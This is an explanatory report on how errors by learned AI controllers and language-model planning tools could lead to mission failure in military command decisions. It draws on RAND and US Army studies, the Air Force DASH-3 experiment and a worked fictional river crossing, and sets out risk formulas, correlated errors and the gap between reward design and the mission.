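# How technical failures of learned AI controllers could cause mission failure in high-consequence military decisions

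## Learned controllers and the command decisions they inform

A learned controller is a system that chooses or recommends actions using a rule learned in training, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Some learned controllers fly aircraft or steer drones. Others identify objects in video, rank targets or draft plans, and an officer decides what to do with the results.

Armies wanted automated help with planning long before machine learning could provide it. *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola et al., 2021) traces American research on automated planning back to the 1990s and finds much the same weakness throughout. Experts had to describe the problem to the software in rigid, exact terms, and every new weapon or tactic required a long and expensive rewrite. A system that learned its own description from real or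 simulated experience would remove the need for this work, which was a major reason the team at the US Army's research laboratory turned to machine learning.

In July 2024, RAND, an American non-profit research institute, published *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025). The study started from the fact that programs trained by reinforcement learning had beaten world experts at complex strategy games. Such programs might also outperform officers in "broad" applications, the study's term for large processes of many steps that end in "few but consequential decisions for a military commander". But nobody could say how often, or how, a technical failure in such a system would lead to mission failure, and the study took up that concern. A technical failure is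 an output that is wrong for the situation the controller was given, whatever happens next. A mission failure is an operation that misses its purpose, or achieves it with consequences the commander had ruled out.

### How reinforcement learning makes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step, the program receives a description of its situation (the state), chooses an available action, and receives a number (the reward). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The policy is close to random early in training, and training repeatedly adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

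Narayanan and colleagues trained an "artificial commander" to fight a simulated battle. Their scenario, Tiger Claw, came from military experts at Fort Benning, Georgia. A Blue task force with tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, artillery, aircraft and drones has to cross the Thar Thar Wadi, destroy a Red force and seize an objective called Lion. The team rebuilt the terrain inside StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, and mapped the game's units onto military ones. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the orders, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Training makes the orders the actor has just given more likely when the battle goes better than the critic predicted, and less likely when it goes worse.

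The trained commander scored slightly more reward than a human player and lost fewer Blue units, but this result comes from only one scenario in one adapted game. One of the questions the project aimed to answer was whether such a controller would still behave sensibly when someone added a detail it had not encountered.

The quantity that training pushes upward has a standard form:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],  with aₜ = π(sₜ)

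| Symbol | Reading in the wadi battle |
|---|---|
| t | one round of looking at the battle and giving orders |
| sₜ | the state: where the units stand and how strong they are |
| aₜ | the action: the orders given in that round |
| π | the policy: the trained rule that turns a state into orders |
| r(sₜ, aₜ) | the reward for that round, for example points for ground gained less points for vehicles lost |
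| γ | the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less |
| E | the average over all the ways the battle might run: luck, enemy moves, starting positions |

Training searches for the policy π that maximizes J. In a briefing, SERC (2025), an American research centre for systems engineering, described the result as a policy that "optimizes expected reward". In a real battle, and in most serious simulations, the controller sees only reports about the state, never the state itself.

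Someone has to make a decision about each symbol before training starts. The reward r is a stand-in for what the commander wants, and the program is trained to maximize r. The average E is taken over the battles that the simulator generates, so a policy can have the best average while doing very badly in a few of them. The discount γ also affects what the program learns, but no commander's written intent contains a value for it. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier experiments on small simulated engagements in which the choice of discount steered the learned behaviour toward different principles of war, such as massing one's forces.

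Learned controllers also depend heavily on the simulator. Learning by trial takes millions of steps, so the trials have to run faster than real time and on many computers at once. They also have to vary, or the policy will fit only one battle. Goecks and colleagues found no simulator that offered all this along with realistic terrain, weapons and communications, so they adapted a game. The programs that beat champions had trained extensively. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 trained for ten months on thousands of graphics processors, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top competitive level in StarCraft II, learned from hundreds of thousands of recorded expert games as well as play against itself.

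### Planning tools built on language models

A planning tool built on a language model learns its policy in two stages. Its developers first train the model to predict text using an enormous body of writing. They then tune it to follow instructions and solve problems, partly by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the quality of its answers. They usually don't train it on repeated simulations of the battle it will help plan. An officer describes the mission, the forces and the ground in a prompt, and the model returns a plan.

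One example is COA-GPT, an experimental planner that the Army tried in July 2026 at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), it is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds by generating and comparing options. The programme's manager, Amar Marathe, says that communicating intent to machines is a major hurdle, which the team addresses by letting soldiers draw on a shared map. Designers of reinforcement learning systems face the same problem when they express the commander's purpose as a numerical reward months ahead, whereas with a language model a tired staff officer has to express it in a prompt or a sketch on the day.

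Both kinds of system give the commander an output whose reasons nobody wrote down, so RAND's question about reinforcement learning also applies to language-model planners, though some of its technical findings fit them less well.

### Who decides, and on what

*Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021) uses the US joint definition of command and control, "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander". The commander rarely works out the plan alone. In the US Army's military decision-making process, a staff of officers studies the mission and drafts several courses of action, which are candidate plans for which units go where, in what order and for what purpose. The staff plays each one through against likely enemy responses, compares them and briefs the commander, who picks one,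 changes it or sends the staff back to work. The chosen plan then becomes orders.

So the commander chooses late in the process, from a short list of options. The person or machine that drafts the list has already ruled out nearly everything the force could have done.

RAND's question concerns the operational level of war, which lies between strategy (what the war is for) and tactics (how to win a given fight). Decisions at this level determine which battles to fight, where, when and with what supplies. An air operations centre, for example, runs an air campaign on a 72-hour planning cycle, and its technical specification lists more than 700 requirements. Walsh and colleagues found that 44 percent of these involve processing information, such as turning a commander's guidance into a master air attack plan, while the rest involve storing and forwarding it. They consider the processing requirements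 the most likely to call for AI.

Most of that work is routine, and an officer can correct a mistake in it the next day. The few decisive choices are when to cross, which axis to attack on, and whether to commit the reserve. They are hard to reverse and have serious consequences for the whole operation.

Any argument against using learned controllers in command has to compare them with the human process for making command decisions, which has its own weaknesses. Narayanan and colleagues observe that a few people often make life-and-death decisions with imperfect information and little time, and that staffs analyse their own side's plans much more than the enemy's aims and abilities. The planning cycle is also slow. Walsh and colleagues report that 20 to 40 percent of air sorties in the 1991 Gulf War changed between conception and execution. Officers reworked those plans by hand, which Walsh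 and colleagues doubt they could do against an opponent of near-equal strength.

### Supplying a fact, recommending a plan, acting

A controller can play three roles in such a decision. One is to supply a fact, such as that an object is a missile launcher. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 for this purpose. Intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Maven's engineers built models to alert them as soon as an object of interest appeared, as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress in May 2026 (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*).

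A learned controller can recommend a plan, as COA-GPT does. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that also makes recommendations, since a commander still picks from the options.

A learned controller can also act by itself. In a trial sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a program from the company Heron Systems flew a simulated F-16 against an experienced Air Force pilot and won 5–0. The program made each turn without human approval, which would have been impossible at that speed. Stanley's statement also mentions Swarm Forge, a project to develop semi-autonomous drone swarms.

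A system's role depends much more on how people use it than on what is inside it. An image recogniser supplies a fact when an analyst looks at its alert, but the same recogniser comes much closer to acting when its output goes straight into a targeting tool. Supplying a fact can also be riskier than proposing a plan, because commanders expect to argue with plans and are less likely to question a symbol on the map. Every course of action they are considering may depend on that symbol.

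### Why command is harder than the games

Walsh and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of games with command. They listed ten features that make a problem hard for a machine, then rated ten games and test environments and ten real command processes on each feature, from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). For the games, 30 percent of the ratings were above zero, compared with 93 percent for the command processes. The median command process had nine of the ten features, while the median game had two or three.

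Comparing the hardest video game on the list with two of the command processes shows a detail that is lost in the averages. The labels below are reworded so that a higher number always means harder.

| Difficulty | StarCraft II | Army decision-making process | Nuclear retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tempo | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Changing environment | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Size of the problem | 2 | 2 | 2 |
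| Interlocking parts | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Scarce data | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Noise and clutter | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance in the results of actions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Missing information | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Stakes | 0 | 3 | 4 |

StarCraft II is fairly similar to Army planning in size, interlocking parts and missing information, so the programs that mastered it solved a relevant problem. But a game's rules and map are fixed, while a sensor manager faces daily changes in the enemy's deployment and in the rules for identifying a target. A game is also its own perfect simulator. The recovery of missing personnel has no simulators and only dozens of past cases, and the Army does not routinely record what its planning process produces. Where military simulators exist, they model physics better than enemy behaviour. The enemy also jams, hides and sets out decoys. Game-playing programs win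 by exploiting regularity, as Walsh and colleagues put it, but in war both nature and the adversary disrupt that regularity.

Walsh and colleagues relied on judgement for these ratings, scoring the games from documents and experience and the command processes from interviews with serving officers. Counting everything above zero also treats a slight difficulty the same as a severe one. The study dates from 2020, before language models brought broad general knowledge to tasks with little data of their own. That knowledge may have made scarce data less of a difficulty, but it doesn't help with an enemy who hides or a goal that nobody has stated clearly. Walsh and colleagues also suspect that the difficulties amplify one another, so that a problem that is both complex and high-stakes is worse than the two difficulties taken separately.

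Bunch and colleagues examined the technology and found that an application needs more training data as it broadens from one task toward a whole command process, perhaps more than the Pentagon can supply for anything but narrow uses. The simulation also has to cover more, and the training, including the reward, becomes harder to define precisely because a broad operation has many conflicting purposes. They found published remedies for many of the individual problems but none for all the problems likely to occur together in a broad military application, so they advise the Pentagon to consider starting small.

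A policy learned by a deep neural network is a huge array of numbers that no officer can read, and complicated military simulators make its results even harder to interpret, according to *Military Decision Support with Actor and Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Bunch and colleagues expect this to confine such systems to processes that humans already perform, where a human can at least judge the answer. However, the strongest reason to want a learned controller in command is that it might handle problems the staff cannot, and the staff would have no way to check its answers to those problems.

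Experiments so far have mostly tested learned controllers on easier problems. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) attributes the interest in reinforcement learning for mission planning partly to the "relative simplicity" of the simulated environment. RAND's *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* used highly simplified missions against enemy air defences and still met significant challenges.

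### Command systems in use in 2026

As officials describe them, the command systems with many American users rely more on image recognition and language models than on reinforcement learning. The largest is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It merges intelligence and other data into one picture for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The growth coincided with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, in which Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, a formal acquisition programme, by the end of the fiscal year. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven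 Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its own access from 1 October.

Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the question was now how to extend this kind of warfare to three million users, not whether it works. The statement gives evidence about speed and volume but no figure for how often the system's outputs were wrong.

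Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's replacement for its separate systems for managing artillery fire, logistics and airspace. It is mainly a shared network and data layer, and learned controllers can enter it through the applications that run on top. Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks built the data layer with the Army, and in October 2026 nine more companies won contracts worth $93.6 million for a year's work on applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). After a July trial at Fort Irwin with some 10,000 participants, the general whose division had tested the prototype called it "functional but not optimized" (Terrill, 2026, *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*). The Army wants to connect two divisions through NGC2 by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions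 using next-gen C2 by year’s end*). The commander in charge of fielding it said that how fast the rest follow depends on funding (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

Thunderforge is the closest match to the case RAND had in mind, because it works on plans for a whole theatre of war. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025. The design combined Scale's software agents with a Microsoft language model and Anduril's Lattice platform, with the Indo-Pacific and European Commands as first users (DefenseScoop (2025)). In an advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". The underlying test seems to have been narrower. According to a summary of the same promotional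 material in *Media Monitor* (2026), an unnamed defence research organisation found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis takes place before the staff drafts any courses of action, so the result is little evidence of the quality of the plans that reach a commander.

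## From technical failure to mission failure when few decisions count

A tool that speeds up planning can still give the commander a bad plan, but a bad plan doesn't always lose the operation. A fictional river crossing illustrates how it can. A brigade has to cross a river at night, take the ridge on the far bank and hold it for the division behind. A learned controller makes recommendations and the commander decides. Most of the controller's output is routine, such as fuel loads, march tables and drone schedules. Five choices are decisive and hard to reverse: when to start, where to cross, what to strike first, when to commit the reserve, and when to halt. For example, once the bridging equipment has gone to the northern site, moving it south takes most of the night.

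### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that are used interchangeably in ordinary speech. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. It is dormant until it produces an error, when it becomes active.

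Suppose the simulator that trained the river-crossing controller never generated a flood. The resulting fault in the policy lies dormant all summer. After a week of rain, the controller takes in the river gauge readings and computes a value that wrongly ranks the southern ford as passable. This error becomes a failure when the controller recommends the ford. If enemy guns had already ruled out the south, the error would not have changed the recommendation and nobody would have noticed it. Many errors never affect a system's external behavior, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, so a clean record over a dry summer is no evidence about how the controller handles high water.

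A failure is a departure from correct service, so identifying one requires a definition of correct service. Under the 2004 definitions, a system can fail by violating its specification, or by meeting a specification that did not adequately describe the system's purpose. A learned controller can easily fail in the second way, because its reward is a large part of its specification. If the reward counts ground gained but leaves out the commander's order that the brigade spare a dam, a controller that recommends striking the dam has acted as it was trained to, but its output is still a technical failure.

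Some sources use these terms in a different order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international software vocabulary in which an error can be a person's mistake and a fault is the form the error takes in the software. Failure comes last in both orders, but two contractors can write "fault" in their incident reports and mean different things.

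The definitions also apply to the headquarters, which is itself a system with the controller as one of its components. When the controller recommends the flooded ford, the headquarters has acquired a fault. The fault stays dormant if nobody reads the recommendation. It becomes an error when the staff's shared map shows the ford as open, and a failure when the headquarters issues the order. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give a peacetime example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no component appears to have failed when examined by itself.

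### Wrong outputs and lost missions

A technical failure and a mission failure can occur together or separately, which gives four cases.

| | Mission succeeds | Mission fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | The controller recommends the northern site. The brigade crosses there and takes the ridge. | The controller recommends the northern site, the best choice on the evidence it had. An enemy reserve that no sensor had detected arrives at dawn and destroys the bridgehead. |
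| **Output wrong** | The controller recommends the flooded ford. A scout wades in, reports the depth, and the commander goes north. | The controller recommends the flooded ford and nobody checks. Vehicles stall in the water and enemy artillery finds them. |

An army that judged its controller by results alone would misread two of these cases. The scout's success would be credited to the controller, and the flood fault would still be in the policy in the next wet week. The dawn counter-attack would count against a recommendation that was sound when the controller made it. Operations on this scale are also rare, so even a fair record of wins and losses would build up slowly.

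Counting every wrong output has the opposite weakness, because it gives a wrong fuel load the same weight as a wrong crossing site. To estimate the risk of mission failure from wrong outputs, the staff needs to know how often the controller errs on each decisive choice, how often someone catches the error, and how much damage an uncaught error does.

### The chance of losing the mission

For each decisive choice, let

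- p be the chance that the controller's output is wrong,
- d be the chance that review corrects a wrong output in time,
- c be the chance that an uncorrected error loses the mission.

The chance that a given choice loses the mission is then p(1 − d)c. If the choices are independent, meaning that an error on one makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, the mission survives only if it survives all five:

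P(mission failure) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ(1 − dᵢ)cᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together over all five choices". The result covers only missions lost through the controller's errors. Losses to bad luck or a clever enemy are additional.

Suppose a controller gets each of five choices wrong 3 percent of the time (p = 0.03), nobody reviews its output (d = 0), and any uncaught error loses the mission (c = 1). The chance of losing the mission is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14 percent. If review catches four errors in five (d = 0.8), the risk per choice falls to 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, and the chance of losing the mission falls to 1 − 0.994⁵, or 3 percent. The army would get the same benefit by cutting the controller's own error rate from 3 percent to 0.6 percent, but that might be much harder.

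The choices in a real operation differ, so the next table keeps p at 0.03 and varies the other two numbers. The values are invented, but their pattern is plausible. The staff has days to check the crossing site but only minutes to check the order that commits the reserve, and once the reserve is committed, the commander has nothing left to repair a mistake with.

| Choice | p | d | c | Chance of losing the mission here |
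|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to start | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45% |
| Where to cross | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96% |
| What to strike first | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.84% |
| When to commit the reserve | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.16% |
| When to halt | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75% |
| **All five** | | | | **5.1%** |

The controller is equally accurate on every decision, yet the decision about the reserve accounts for about two-fifths of the risk. Halving the error rate on that decision would reduce the total risk to 4.0 percent, while halving it on the start time would reduce the total only to 4.8 percent.

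A staff would struggle to put a figure on c, but researchers have a method for something close to it. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, a study with Air Force Research Laboratory funding, define the criticality of a moment as the reward an agent can expect to lose if it acts at random for n steps and then returns to its policy:

criticality(t, n) = E[R | policy throughout] − E[R | n random actions from time t, then policy]

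R is the discounted sum of rewards from time t onward. To estimate the difference, they save a game at time t, replay it many times with random actions, and compare the average result with the original. This is too slow for live use, so they also use a faster substitute based on the gap between the agent's ratings of its best and worst available actions.

They tested the substitute measure on Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, over 100 games. For one agent, 47 percent of deaths came just after a moment in the top 5 percent of the measure. For a second agent, trained by a different method, the figure was 22 percent. Both figures would be about 5 percent if losses were unrelated to the measure. So losses cluster around a few decisions, at least in this game, but most deaths came after moments the measure had not flagged.

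Applying the method to a river crossing would take some care. A trained controller's mistakes usually look sensible, unlike random actions, and can do more or less damage than random ones. Grushin and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition gives a low score to a moment when the policy is already making a fatal choice, since random actions can hardly do worse. A brigade also cannot save its battle and replay it, so its staff would have to estimate c from wargames or a simulator, and any errors in how these represent the enemy would carry over into the estimate.

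### When errors come together

The 14 percent figure assumes that the five errors are independent, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. At the opposite extreme, the errors coincide completely. For example, one corrupted map makes all five recommendations wrong, and without it all five are right. With p = 0.03, d = 0 and c = 1, the chance of losing the mission then falls to 3 percent.

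Missions fail less often when the errors coincide, but each failure can do more damage. The average number of wrong choices per mission is 0.15 in both cases. With independent errors, 94 percent of the lost missions contain exactly one wrong choice, so a commander who has crossed in the wrong place may still halt in time and save most of the brigade. When the errors coincide, every lost mission includes a bad start, a bad site, a bad first strike, a misspent reserve and a halt order that comes too late, so no correct choice limits the damage.

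Errors that occur together can also make failure more likely if they aggravate each other. *Mission Based Risk Assessment (MBRA)*, a briefing by Brunton and Saunders for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes an aircraft facing three threats. A directed-energy weapon might warm the aircraft's skin without harming it. A heat-seeking missile would probably not lock on unless it found an unusually hot spot. A cyber or jamming attack might delay the aircraft's internal communications by a second. Assessors who consider each threat separately rate the risk as low. But when the threats are combined, the warmed skin gives the missile a hot spot to track, the delay lets it get closer, and the aircraft is destroyed.

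The same thing could happen at the river. Suppose that starting an hour late causes the mission to fail one time in ten, as does choosing the slower crossing site, but that doing both leaves the bridge exposed at daybreak and causes failure nine times in ten. With independent errors at p = 0.03 and no review, the risk of mission failure from these two choices is about 0.7 percent, because the controller rarely gets both wrong. If the errors always coincide, the risk is 0.03 × 0.9, or 2.7 percent. An analyst who estimated c for each choice separately and multiplied would get 0.6 percent, less than a quarter of the risk when the errors coincide.

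Tests of software agents built on language models suggest that real errors are far from independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents broke the hard rules of a task on the same test mission. Two agents running on the same model failed together on 36.3 percent of missions, compared with the 14.6 percent expected if their failures had been independent. Joint failures were also unusually common among agents that never saw each other's output, so passing bad work from one to the other cannot fully explain the association. Using models from different vendors reduced the association but did not remove it, which also weakens the case for using a second model as a backup. Pan and colleagues cite results of this kind as a reason not to multiply component reliabilities as if their failures were independent.

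Errors are also linked over time. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026), agents on long tasks got 58 percent of steps right in the first third of a run and 44 percent in the last third, and they rarely recovered after a first mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such work, concludes that independence between errors is a useful starting assumption but has not been confirmed as a general rule, and that the evidence suggests runs either go well or go badly wrong.

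None of these agents was planning a battle, so the figures don't transfer to a headquarters. But if a controller misreads the river at the start, the error will probably affect its later recommendations, and the answer for five choices probably lies between the two extremes.

### A better average and a worse controller

Decisive choices make up so little of a controller's output that they barely affect its average score. Suppose the river-crossing controller produces 1,000 outputs during the operation, 995 routine and five decisive. If it got all five decisive choices wrong and everything else right, it would score 99.5 percent.

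A less extreme comparison shows the problem for a buyer choosing between two products. Assume that no one reviews the output, errors are independent, a wrong decisive choice always loses the mission, and a wrong routine output never does.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on 995 routine outputs | 1% | 3% |
| Error rate on 5 decisive choices | 10% | 2% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 97.0% |
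| Chance of losing the mission | 41% | 10% |

Controller A scores higher on any test whose questions match the mix of situations in daily use, but it fails the mission four times as often. This could easily happen because most training data comes from routine situations, while decisive ones are rare and differ from one another.

Ranking B above A depends on routine errors being harmless. B makes about 30 of them per operation and A about 10. If each routine error had more than about a one-in-fifty chance of losing the mission, A would be the better choice. A rate that high is conceivable in a badly organised headquarters, where a wrong fuel load can strand a battalion without anyone noticing. The buyer therefore needs to know which outputs the operation depends on before the two accuracy scores are useful.

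An average success rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running an agent several times on each task. If p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p̂ − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both score 80 percent. One always passes the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other passes each task four times in five, so its consistency is 0.36. A commander can learn which problems to keep away from the first agent, but can't predict when the second will fail.

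Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but their overall measure of reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates, improved only slightly. Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models. The researchers deliberately left the severity of harmful errors out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and catastrophically the other 1 percent would still have a good average. The tasks involved refunds and web searches, with no enemy trying to mislead the agent, so agents would presumably be less reliable on a battlefield.

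### The DASH-3 experiment

In late 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment in Las Vegas that produced a number much like the p in the formula. Deb Henley describes the experiment, the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH-3), in the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Six companies and one in-house software team brought AI tools that generate courses of action, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kind of problem. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. Others were unusual, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was adrift.

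The human planners took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the options from the best of them met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiment, also said that his staff saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. In the previous round, which involved matching weapons to targets, software and people made errors at about the same rate.

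Most of the caveats come from Ohlund's interview in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers wanted to take the planners outside their normal training, so they gave them an hour for problems that mixed air, sea, space and cyber operations, and deliberately put them under stress. Most of the participants knew air operations best. One enlisted airman had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* describes the participants as a mix of junior and senior operators.

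The data were also unfamiliar. Planners normally work on classified networks with real performance figures for weapons and jammers, but the Air Force substituted unclassified approximations so that the companies could take part. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile statistics. Under pressure, the people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

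The winning tool's developers had "normalized all the data" in that briefing, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages into a form the software could use. In a real operation, the staff would receive a briefing in whatever state the intelligence section left it, and somebody would have to repeat that work quickly every time the situation changed.

The 97 percent is also the score of the best tool tested. Henley and Breaking Defense don't give the other tools' scores or say how many plans the evaluators marked. When several tools are compared on a short test, luck probably helps the winner, so its score will tend to overstate how well it would do next time. An army that bought one of the other tools would learn nothing about it from this figure.

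The figure also doesn't measure how bad the remaining 3 percent were. A viability score counts an invalid plan that any captain would throw out the same as one that looks fine, though the second is more serious. A plan could presumably be scored as viable and still need work, since one participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs to Henley as "about 80% solutions". Weather entered the experiment only when human controllers announced that an airfield had closed or a flight was late.

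Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's planning model requires for an executable plan. If, for example, a tool were right 97 percent of the time at each step and the steps were independent, the whole plan would be right 67 percent of the time (0.97¹³). Research on agents uses the same kind of calculation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the chance of success after t steps as pᵗ, where p is the chance that a step is right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that even at 99 percent per step, the chance of a perfect run drops below half at 69 steps.

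But the 67 percent should not be taken as a forecast. The same arithmetic applied to the human planners gives 0.48¹³, or one sound plan in about 14,000 attempts. Air forces do better than that because people go back and repair earlier steps, which the simple formula leaves out, according to both agent papers. Whether software can also do this has to be tested. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three planning functions from different companies into one workflow. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that early trends showed faster decisions but that the data analysis was still going on. Comparing the error rate of the whole chain with the rates of its three parts would show whether mistakes accumulate or cancel out.

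A later DASH experiment mixed Air Force and Space Force personnel. Henley's account of it, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, includes no viability score. In it, Ohlund says the series is moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those problems are closer to the five choices at the river, and plans for them will be harder to mark as right or wrong.

### Is the human figure the one that matters?

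A supporter of these tools could accept every caveat and still object that the commander's alternative to a controller is a tired staff, not perfection. If the staff's options are sound 48 percent of the time and the tool's 97 percent, worrying about the last 3 percent looks perverse.

The DASH-3 figures make the objection very strong. With p = 0.52 for the human staff, no review and every error fatal, the formula gives the brigade a 97 percent chance of losing the mission, against 14 percent with the tool. Review could in principle close the gap, since officers may be better at spotting each other's mistakes than a machine's. But to equalize the risks, review would need to catch 94 percent of the human errors and none of the machine's.

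The weak point is the 52 percent figure, which measures how often strained people produced an unsound option on problems chosen to be strange to them, not how often a commander chooses an unsound plan after review. Staffs produce several options because some will be bad. If each of three options independently has a 48 percent chance of being viable, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one is, and the commander has a staff to help find it. On a familiar problem with real data, the human error rate would presumably be lower even before review. If it were 10 percent, review would need to catch 70 percent of human errors and none of the machine's for the two final error rates to be equal, which is still demanding but no longer absurd.

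The comparison also changes when many units use the same controller. If ten brigades are crossing ten rivers and each has a 3 percent chance of choosing a fatal site, an average of 0.3 crossings will fail whether human staffs or controllers do the planning. Ten separate staffs would almost never lose more than one or two crossings, but ten copies of one controller could lose all ten on the same night if rain exposes a gap in their training. Human staffs share schools and doctrine, so they aren't fully independent either, but they differ from one another more than copies of a program do.

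Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, raise a related worry about rare events. They ask whether a military should automate lethal decisions using a prediction with 99 percent confidence if the other 1 percent is likely to have irreversible strategic consequences. They fear a "fragility trap", in which a command system becomes faster and more accurate on everything it has trained for but brittle when faced with the surprise that decides the war. They give no measurements to support this argument. They also need a comparison with human staffs, just as DASH-3 needs a better one, because surprise attacks have caught many human staffs unprepared. Their argument implies that the comparison should be made on rare, decisive cases.

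The comparison should also include speed, because an answer can be wrong if it comes late. Simpson and colleagues accept that a force under attack by hypersonic missiles may have to leave its defence to a machine because doing nothing would be so harmful, while a decision to launch such missiles depends more on context than on speed. The value of speed also varies in the river crossing. Saving 18 minutes could decide whether the reserve arrives in time, but it matters very little when the staff has three days to choose the crossing site and can send somebody to measure the river's depth.

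## Ways in which learned controllers fail

The formula for mission failure takes p, the chance of a wrong output, as given, but p combines errors with different causes, and a test that exposes one cause can miss another. Training may have rewarded the wrong thing or used a simulator that differs from real combat. An enemy may find a situation the controller handles badly. A planner built on a language model may invent a fact, ignore a limit or give different answers to the same question. The controller may also assign high confidence to any of these wrong outputs.

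### The reward is not the mission

Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute that is meant to let the leader of a small unit rehearse a plan in simulation or ask for a better one. It links the Tactical Assault Kit, a map and planning tool that American forces already carry, to a combat simulator. In the test, a friendly squad of about ten soldiers had to attack and destroy an enemy squad in Razish, a mock village at Fort Irwin. The controller received the squad's coordinates and the enemy's, and learned by trial and error from these rewards:

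| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (success, episode ends) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (failure, episode ends) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| A decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| 5,000 steps reached (episode ends) | 0 |

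A squad that moves at random almost never wins a firefight, so it would almost never receive the +5. The tiny rewards for getting closer give it feedback to learn from until it starts winning.

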